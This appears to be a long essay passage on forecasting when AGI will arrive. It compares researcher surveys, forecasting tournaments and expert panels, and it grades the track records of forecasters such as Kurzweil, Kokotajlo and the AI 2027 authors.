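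But OpenAI asked its researchers to compare today's AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI, so the 1.3 figure excludes whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, though not by much. The question is still better than Anthropic's emoji poll because it makes people think about what they would give up.

Tadepalli's evidence from Google DeepMind is more speculative. Six months earlier, DeepMind's public models were well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. They have since caught up, even though DeepMind's reported results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If internal AI were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

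Tadepalli's objection about superintelligence would apply even if METR were exactly right. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate AI research but doubt that superintelligence will soon follow, for example because AI companies would still have to collect data from fields outside their own. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to argue for it. METR studied how fast AI research is going at one company, and nothing it measured bears on whether superintelligence would soon follow automation. Lifland and colleagues' 35% to 65% forecast depends on that step, so a reader who already doubted it has much less reason to adopt the forecast than someone who took it for granted.

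### Moving on evidence that outsiders can't see

Outsiders can check some of METR's conclusions much better than others. They can test Anthropic's public models and compare them with other companies' models, but they can't check the scores of the unreleased models. The public version also leaves out most of METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the 80% figure.

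That judgment deserves some weight because METR kept control of its conclusions and publicly criticised both the redactions and Anthropic's earlier arguments. According to Mowshowitz, its staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so they weren't simply confirming what they already believed. Greenblatt, a well-informed outsider, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

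Company summaries deserve less trust. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version added that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version made progress sound slower than the private one did, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic was exaggerating for effect.

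Someone who trusted Kokotajlo's model in August would have given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times or more, which is odds of at least 24 to 1 against. To reach even odds, they would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 24. The published scores can hardly be that strong, since METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall pace of 1.3, but the redacted evidence might be. Alternatively, they could decide that the August model was badly wrong, but then they should also be wary of the February 2027 date, which comes from the same model.

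A reader who is unsure whether to accept the 1.7 can combine the old forecast and the new one, weighting them by how likely the 1.7 is to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 85% if the 1.7 is right and 25% if it isn't. Somebody who gives the 1.7 a 50% chance of being right would get 55%, and somebody who gives it 20% would get 37%. Both have good reason to take 2027 seriously, but only the first should think a superhuman AI researcher is more likely than not by then.

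Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. That would help, but it might not settle the argument. METR says that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic could also help a lot by publishing how fast its experimental compute has grown relative to the earlier trend, and by asking its staff what they would give up to keep their AI.

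A test of research ability would help too. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters for the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When they were asked to assume that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The groups were tiny, but such a result would apparently bring them close to agreement. METR could test released models for this ability without any company's permission to publish the results.

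## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 18 people in their pilot. Other surveys and tournaments have covered far more, in one case 2,778 AI researchers. The median dates for something like AGI in these larger studies range from 2030 to 2116. Much of that range comes from differences in who answered and how the organisers worded the question.

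### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Since 2016, Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they emailed about 20,000 researchers, offered each $50 and got replies from 15%.

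Some respondents answered questions about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others answered questions about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups had to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

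Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The two dates should be about the same, but they never have been:

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One possible cause is that the people asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, before giving a date for all occupations. Thinking of such a job would probably lead people to give a later date.

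The form of the question mattered too. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 or 40 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The same survey can therefore support 2040, 2057 or 2116, and anyone who cites it should say which question they mean. Grace and colleagues concede that effects this large suggest that even the averaged answers aren't an accurate guide.

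Wording doesn't always change the answer this much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four differently worded questions about human extinction or something similarly bad gave median answers of 5% or 10%. This consistency is reassuring, although people may tend to write 5% when they mean a small chance.

Other answers are hard to reconcile. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that, two years after machines can do every task better than people, AI will be vastly better than people at every profession. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this absurd, because a machine built so differently from a human could hardly be better at everything but only slightly. A strict reading of "vastly" could partly justify the researchers' answer, but 10% is hard to defend when the median respondent also gave about even odds to the argument that such AI would make technological progress ten times faster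 within five years.

Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had a 15% response rate, and a commenter suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open it. Grace and colleagues had kept the invitation vague about the topic to prevent this. When they compared samples of people who had and hadn't replied, they found that researchers in industry and those with many citations were underrepresented, though forecasts didn't differ significantly by citation count. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the sample, but most of the forecasts came from people who hadn't thought a great deal about the question.

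### A milestone expected around 2054

According to Todd, the median researcher in the December 2024 round expected AI to solve a major unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

The 2023 version of the question asked when AI could solve such a problem "without more input from humans", so a solution that needed human guidance wouldn't count. But AI Impacts counted a milestone as feasible once a leading lab could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. If the 2024 round used the same rule, a solution in September 2026 means the milestone became feasible in about September 2025, nine months after the survey.

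A median doesn't show how surprised the researchers should be. Someone who thought the chance was the same every year, with a median wait of 30 years, would have given about a 4% chance to a solution by September 2026. Events with a 4% chance do happen, but this one is strong evidence against whatever view produced the forecast. It would raise the odds of a rival view that had given it a 40% chance, relative to that one, by a factor of 10.

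The claim that the researchers reasoned badly is harder to support. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems with answers that a computer can check, and until late 2024 the best AI score on it was 2%. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI's o3 raised that to 24%. Some respondents may have answered before they could have known about this result. But a forecast of 2054 implied almost no progress towards research mathematics for many years, in a field where AI had just begun to improve very quickly. A forecaster who took the trend seriously would at least have given a wide range that included the late 2020s.

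Another panel gave much earlier dates for a similar milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to question the same people repeatedly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel's 339 experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Helping is much easier than solving a problem alone, so we can't conclude from the two surveys that LEAP's experts were wiser. The experts also disagreed widely about the chance by 2030. A quarter put it at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

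### What "unlikely" leaves open

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. This figure also appears in the earlier exchange about expected value.

"Unlikely" has no agreed numerical meaning. In one of their questions, Grace and colleagues defined "very unlikely" as below 10% and "unlikely" as 10% to 40%. The 76% figure comes without such a scale, so it can't be turned into a probability, because a respondent who meant 30% and one who meant 1% could both be in that majority.

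Suppose 40% of the respondents had in mind a 20% chance, 36% a 3% chance, and the remaining 24% a 60% chance. The average would be about 23%. If the first two groups meant 5% and 1% instead, the average would still be about 17%, because most of it comes from the minority who didn't call AGI unlikely. These invented numbers show that a large majority can say "unlikely" while the average is well above 10%. People who want to justify spending on safety can't cite the survey as evidence of a 10% chance either, because the doubters may have meant 1%.

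The AAAI question was also about a method, scaling, and gave no date. A respondent could be certain that scaling will fail and still expect researchers to reach AGI by 2032 with something better, or could think that scaling will work but take until 2070. The answer is evidence against arguments like Aschenbrenner's, which extend straight lines on a graph to AGI, but it would be stronger evidence if the respondents had explained where they expected the lines to stop.

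### The tournament of 2022

Survey respondents usually face no penalty for being wrong. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, gave its 169 participants incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology. Others were superforecasters, most of whom had earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

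The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened, and the last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
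|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

These are likelihood ratios, and if the four outcomes were independent, their product would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four depended heavily on how fast language models improved, and two were about mathematics. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1. That is a good reason to give the experts more weight on AI, but not to ignore the superforecasters.

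Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This is partly because the superforecasters' forecasts were closer on climate technology. Renewable hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024; the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year; the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

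The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, but faster change came in only one. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may just have had the optimism about technology that leads people to become experts in it. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. An observer in 2022 who knew only that specialists expect more of their technology than generalists do could not have told which group to believe.

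Neither group did better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, the result supports starting from a trend line and departing from it only for a good reason. The median of everybody's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

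### Forecasters who expected AGI by 2030

The tournament's participants mostly came from outside the AI safety community. A survey by AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, drew on people much closer to it. At the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom came through its newsletter and posts on X, predicted where AI would be by the end of that year. Three quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI scored their answers, in an analysis written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

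| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
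| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two medians were almost exactly right, and one of the other three was too high. The revenue forecast was much worse. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would still have produced only $19.2 billion. Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for the danger that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, which it did.

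Half of these forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, using the same definition as the researchers whose combined forecast in 2023 was 2047. Part of the 17-year difference may come from the time between the surveys, since AI Impacts' own date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The rest probably comes from who chose to answer. Subscribers to a newsletter about AI progress are more likely than a typical researcher to think progress is fast.

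Anthropic's surveys show how wide such differences can be. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Most of the staff also think that by then AI could handle four fifths or more of the work they do now, a view that only 5% of American workers hold about their own jobs. The staff know more about AI, use it more and may have seen unreleased models. They also chose to work at an AI company, do jobs that suit AI unusually well and talk to one another every day. Measuring the gap does not show how much of it comes from knowledge.

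### What the June 2026 medians mean

LEAP has the broadest membership of these groups, including AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its members about AGI, which it defined as a commercial AI system that

- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and
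- costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates seem to conflict with the views of almost everyone in the AI safety community.

The bar is high, however. The word "every" means that a single hard-to-automate occupation could delay AGI for years. The question was also when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and people may take a while to agree.

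Both medians also assume that this happens before 2100, to which the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the dates are later. The experts' conditional forecast was 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so they think AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. Medians of separate answers don't combine exactly, but the error should be small compared with the range. News reports that give 2050 as the experts' median overstate their confidence, though the experts were far from dismissing AGI, since they gave it roughly a 20% chance by 2039.

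One forecast in the same survey soon looked too low. When the survey began, the best AI could do tasks that take humans about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability, by METR's measure. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel's figures imply that horizons would double about every seven months, as in METR's long-run trend, rather than at the much faster pace since 2024. The median expert didn't expect eight-hour tasks until 2030, and the superforecasters said 2028, though even doubling every seven months would reach them in autumn 2027. So the experts either expected a slowdown or, more likely, didn't work out what the trend implied.

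Other LEAP forecasts have also been too low. Todd, a member of the panel, compared several with the results:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | below 32% for most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming) at the end of 2026 | averages well below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
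| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd, who has argued publicly that AGI may come soon, chose these questions himself. Timing is another source of bias. When a figure is rising steadily, a forecast for the end of 2026 can be shown to be too low before December, but not too high. Scoring all the forecasts in January will be fairer, but it is very unlikely to change the result on FrontierMath, where AI reached almost three times the score that an unusually optimistic panel member had predicted. Most of the panel was right, though, that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

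The panel has raised its forecast of AI's impact by 2040. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The superforecasters moved further, which closed about half of the gap between the groups. The panel's AGI forecasts predate OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution and METR's report on Anthropic, so its next ones may well put AGI earlier.

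A panel's answers can also be misreported. In an early LEAP question, members estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a slow, moderate or rapid scenario best matched what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented these estimates as the chance of each scenario. But somebody who is sure that progress will be moderate, and expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20% for the rapid scenario while giving it no chance. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the report after complaints, and titotal, who had found the errors in *AI 2027*, published a full explanation.

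### From benchmark scores to a date for AGI

People who forecast benchmarks well have so far not agreed about when AGI will arrive, so their accuracy is not a reason to give any particular date special weight. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be luck. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous people thought AI, or anything else, would be by 2100.

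People can agree on what a benchmark result will be and still disagree about what it means for progress towards AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, whose timelines differ mainly because Erdil trusts benchmarks less than Lifland does as a measure of that progress. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts wouldn't show which of them is right.

Superforecasters made the same distinction about their own profession. In early 2026, their median forecast was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, in 2028, while the experts' median was 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute called the superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* replies that many of them expected an early win because they thought the test was flawed. They objected that it compares AI with a human result from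 2024, includes many questions about weather, sport and finance, and gives AI developers repeated chances to pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it benefits from this interpretation, but the reasons come from the forecasters' own written answers.

The record of underestimation should still move the group dates somewhat earlier. A crude upper estimate of the shift assumes that LEAP's experts expected AI to improve at the pace implied by a doubling every seven months, that the true figure is 3.6 months, and that their whole wait for AGI should shrink in proportion. The 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would then become about 12, giving a date of 2038, which is still nine years after the end of Hassabis's window. This correction is too small if progress keeps accelerating, as the AI Futures Project expects, but too large if most of the 24 years reflect work on which AI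 is improving much more slowly than it is on software. How much of the wait the experts attribute to such work can't be determined from LEAP's median dates alone.

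## The records of individual forecasters

A panel's median date doesn't show which of its members reason best. One way to choose among them is to look for people who have been right before. This is hard because few people have made enough dated predictions about AI to show much about their skill, and graders can disagree widely about the same predictions.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

There is some evidence that people tend to predict AI about twenty years ahead, whenever they make the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions, published since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Of the 62 by experts, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed had given similar waiting times. The paper found little support for another popular theory, that people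 predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no special skill. Their best evidence is that experts' dates often differed by 50 years, so most of them had to be wrong. The resemblance between experts' predictions and failed ones is weaker evidence. It shows that people chose similar waiting times, but a 2010 prediction that AI was 20 years away hasn't failed yet, and 2030 is now a fairly ordinary forecast. Forecasts also no longer all follow this pattern. Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, which is much shorter than the usual waiting time, though he may be wrong for other reasons.

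The paper's distinction between grind and insight is more useful. People can predict grind, meaning steady progress from work and money, reasonably well, but they are bad at predicting when somebody will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought probably wasn't about to be solved because it had been open for so long. The proof came 14 years later, with the help of an AI that a company had built largely through grind. Predictable investment can evidently produce insights whose timing nobody could have predicted, so the distinction is less helpful for forecasting AI than it looked in 2012.

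### Scoring the futurists

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy tried to find out how accurate forecasts are when they look at least ten years ahead, but reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he could learn very little from past attempts. Many were too vague to judge. For example, one forecast from 1964 was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it isn't clear whether a good chess computer would count. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is very well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each, but badly calibrated if they were 90% sure. And without a simple baseline, such as extending the trend, nobody can tell how hard the predictions were.

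This is as much a problem for sceptics who dismiss AGI because past futurists were wrong as for anyone who cites the futurists' successes. Two people have nevertheless tried to score futurists, and they reached very different conclusions.

The programmer Dan Luu graded predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Among those whose predictions were specific enough to score, none exceeded 10% accuracy. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%. Luu found that the worst forecasters applied one big idea, often exponential growth, to every subject and never studied their own mistakes. The better forecasters, whom he picked from memory, mostly knew their subjects in depth. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, but mainly by taking the safe side of other people's rash predictions.

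One of Luu's examples should caution anyone who extrapolates trends. In 1998 Patrick Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would keep getting cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that people would have a huge number of them at home by 2005.

Karnofsky judged futurists more favorably in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to grade the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for predicting well. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Its last column shows the score if every ambiguous case or near miss is counted as wrong.

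| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky argues that today's AI forecasters work much harder at their predictions than these writers did, and he thinks people should take them seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov. Luu accuses him of rounding up, partly because he leaves near misses out of the calculation. But all three writers still score far above Luu's futurists in the last column. Luu's stricter reading of predictions probably explains more of the gap than the treatment of near misses does. For example, Arb gave credit for some statements that something "may well" happen, which Luu would not have scored.

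Most of these predictions had no date, which is the more serious problem for a debate about timing. For those, Arb used the average waiting time from the same writer's dated predictions. The scores therefore mostly measure whether the writers were right about what would happen, while people who disagree about AGI mainly disagree about when. Only 18 of the predictions that Arb could mark right or wrong were difficult, about technology and clearly dated. Eleven of those were right, which is impressive, but the sample is tiny.

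Luu also disputes that the newer forecasts are much more rigorous. Good forecasters state probabilities, but stating a probability doesn't help if the forecaster made up the most important input. Cotra didn't quite make up her rate of algorithmic progress, but it is a good example of the danger.

### Ray Kurzweil's four scores

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has probably published more dated predictions about technology than anyone else in this debate. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 in detail. His score depends enormously on who does the grading:

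| Grader | What they graded | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Nine volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong | 172 statements about 2009 from the same book | 42% |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | The same 172 statements | 30% |
| Luu | A list of predictions on Wikipedia | 7% |

The first figure, from IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), includes 13 predictions that Kurzweil called "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years. The volunteers' figures, from Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), include statements they rated only "weakly true".

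Vague wording explains much of the disagreement. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, because they would be small enough to embed in clothing and the environment. Taken literally, this was false. A generous grader could call it correct by taking it to mean that people would use smartphones and other small devices, but that reading makes the prediction trivial because, as IEEE Spectrum points out, such devices were already on sale when he made it.

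Graders also have to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil scored one out of two. If the volunteer had treated the sentence as a single prediction, Kurzweil would have scored zero.

A forecaster's score also depends on how the graders' ratings are combined. When another group of volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019, 12% of their ratings were "true" and 52% were "false". Luu instead averaged the ratings for each statement, and only three statements (3%) came out as "true". But the share that came out as "false" was also lower, at 30%, because averaging pulls a statement towards the middle of the scale when graders disagree. Kurzweil did badly on 2019 by either method,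 but the 3% figure makes his record look worse than the ratings justify.

Ray Kurzweil's best-known prediction is that an AI will be able to pass as human by 2029. It is still open, and he has bet $20,000 on it. He expected researchers to get there by reverse engineering the human brain, which isn't how anyone built today's systems. If AGI arrives in 2029, many people will credit him with predicting it, even though he may have been wrong about how it would be built.

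### What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026) calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the publication date could take the scenario for a slightly garbled history.

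*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024, judging 19 right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong. He was right about seven of nine for 2022, five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. His estimate of the computing power behind the largest training run of 2024 was among his best predictions, while his claim that by 2024 the hype would be fading and chatbots would no longer be gaining users quickly was among his worst. He predicted the technology better than its social effects and, if anything, underestimated what AI would be able to do.

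That is a very good record for a story its author offered as only one way things might go. But the grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the grader changed some scores after showing them to Lifland, by then Kokotajlo's colleague. Some predictions, such as "the hype is building", were also easy to satisfy. Under the same scoring system, Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 out of 2 and Asimov 0.82, but Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo at most about three.

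Comparing Kokotajlo with other people who followed AI closely in 2021 would be more informative, but nobody seems to have collected their forecasts. It's therefore hard to say how much of his success came from unusual judgment and how much from knowledge that was common in a small field. Readers may also have heard of his scenario only because it turned out well, though OpenAI hired him about a year after he published it, before most of its predictions could be checked, which counts against that explanation.

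### AI 2027 at three quarters speed

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it makes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each number with what had happened and calculated a pace of progress, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast as the scenario. In February they put the overall pace at about 65%. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was 75%. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

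| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Yearly revenue of the leading AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

(The last row comes from Todd, and the company is Anthropic.)

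The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped their predictions by category before averaging. Without that step, the February figure would have been 75% (mean) or 84% (median). This would have made their predictions look more accurate, but they considered it a worse method. They also had to choose a baseline for METR's time horizons. Progress was at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the curve in the published scenario, which contained an error, and at 104% when measured against a typical run of their model.

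They then converted the pace into dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, a stage that starts 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the stage would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. These dates assume that everything slows by the same proportion. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after accounting for this they estimated that the stage would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

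The newsletter Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and the building of data centres. On uplift, the AI Futures Project gave itself only 17%. This is a strong objection, because the second half of the story depends on uplift. In a reply to a reader, the project said it had set its starting estimate too high, before METR's trial found that AI was slowing programmers down. By late 2025, uplift had reached roughly the level the project thought it was at early that year. The project called the low grade "arguably" unfair. The grade seems fair, since a forecast with a wrong starting point is still wrong, but the project was more mistaken about the level of uplift than about its direction.

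By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, they thought AI's contribution to progress at the company was five months ahead of the scenario. Within nine months, uplift had gone from their worst measure to one of their best. Some of that was real acceleration, but the size of the swing also shows how hard uplift is to measure.

The authors wrote a scenario that moved faster than their own median forecasts, so they should have expected reality to lag behind it, and the lag doesn't mean they were too optimistic. Progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace is close to what somebody with Kokotajlo's original median of 2028 would have predicted.

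The qualitative predictions in *AI 2027* are harder to grade, a problem the scenario shares with Kurzweil's books. It describes an AI company sidelining or firing "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027. In 2026 the US government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in both, with commitments to safety treated as disloyalty. The comparison is reasonable, but a strict grader would say that the predicted event hasn't happened.

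### Todd's misses in mathematics

Todd's October 2026 review of his own forecasts is unusual because he had given numbers beforehand and then reported where they were wrong. In August 2025 he estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". His forecast that METR's 80% time horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026 seems to be on track.

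Todd attributes his slow forecasts to two mistakes. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate midway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 10% to 12% as equal to a rise from 2% to 4%, although doubling a low score is a much bigger advance.

Correcting both would have helped, but not enough. Forecasters often extrapolate benchmark scores using the odds of a right answer, which can keep growing steadily as the score approaches 100%. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 24% to about 40% during 2025, which roughly doubled the odds from 0.32 to 0.67. A careful forecaster who extended that trend for another year would have predicted 58%, which is much closer than Todd's forecast but still far below the actual 94% (odds of about 16).

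Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. He reckoned that someone who expected their six-month predictions to take between six and 18 months to come true would have been mostly right.

### Famous mistakes, optimistic and sceptical

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would do better than them within five years. He allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton has since said that he was thinking only of reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to do and take responsibility for the results. AI could have matched them at reading scans by 2021 without replacing them, so his advice didn't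 follow from his forecast.

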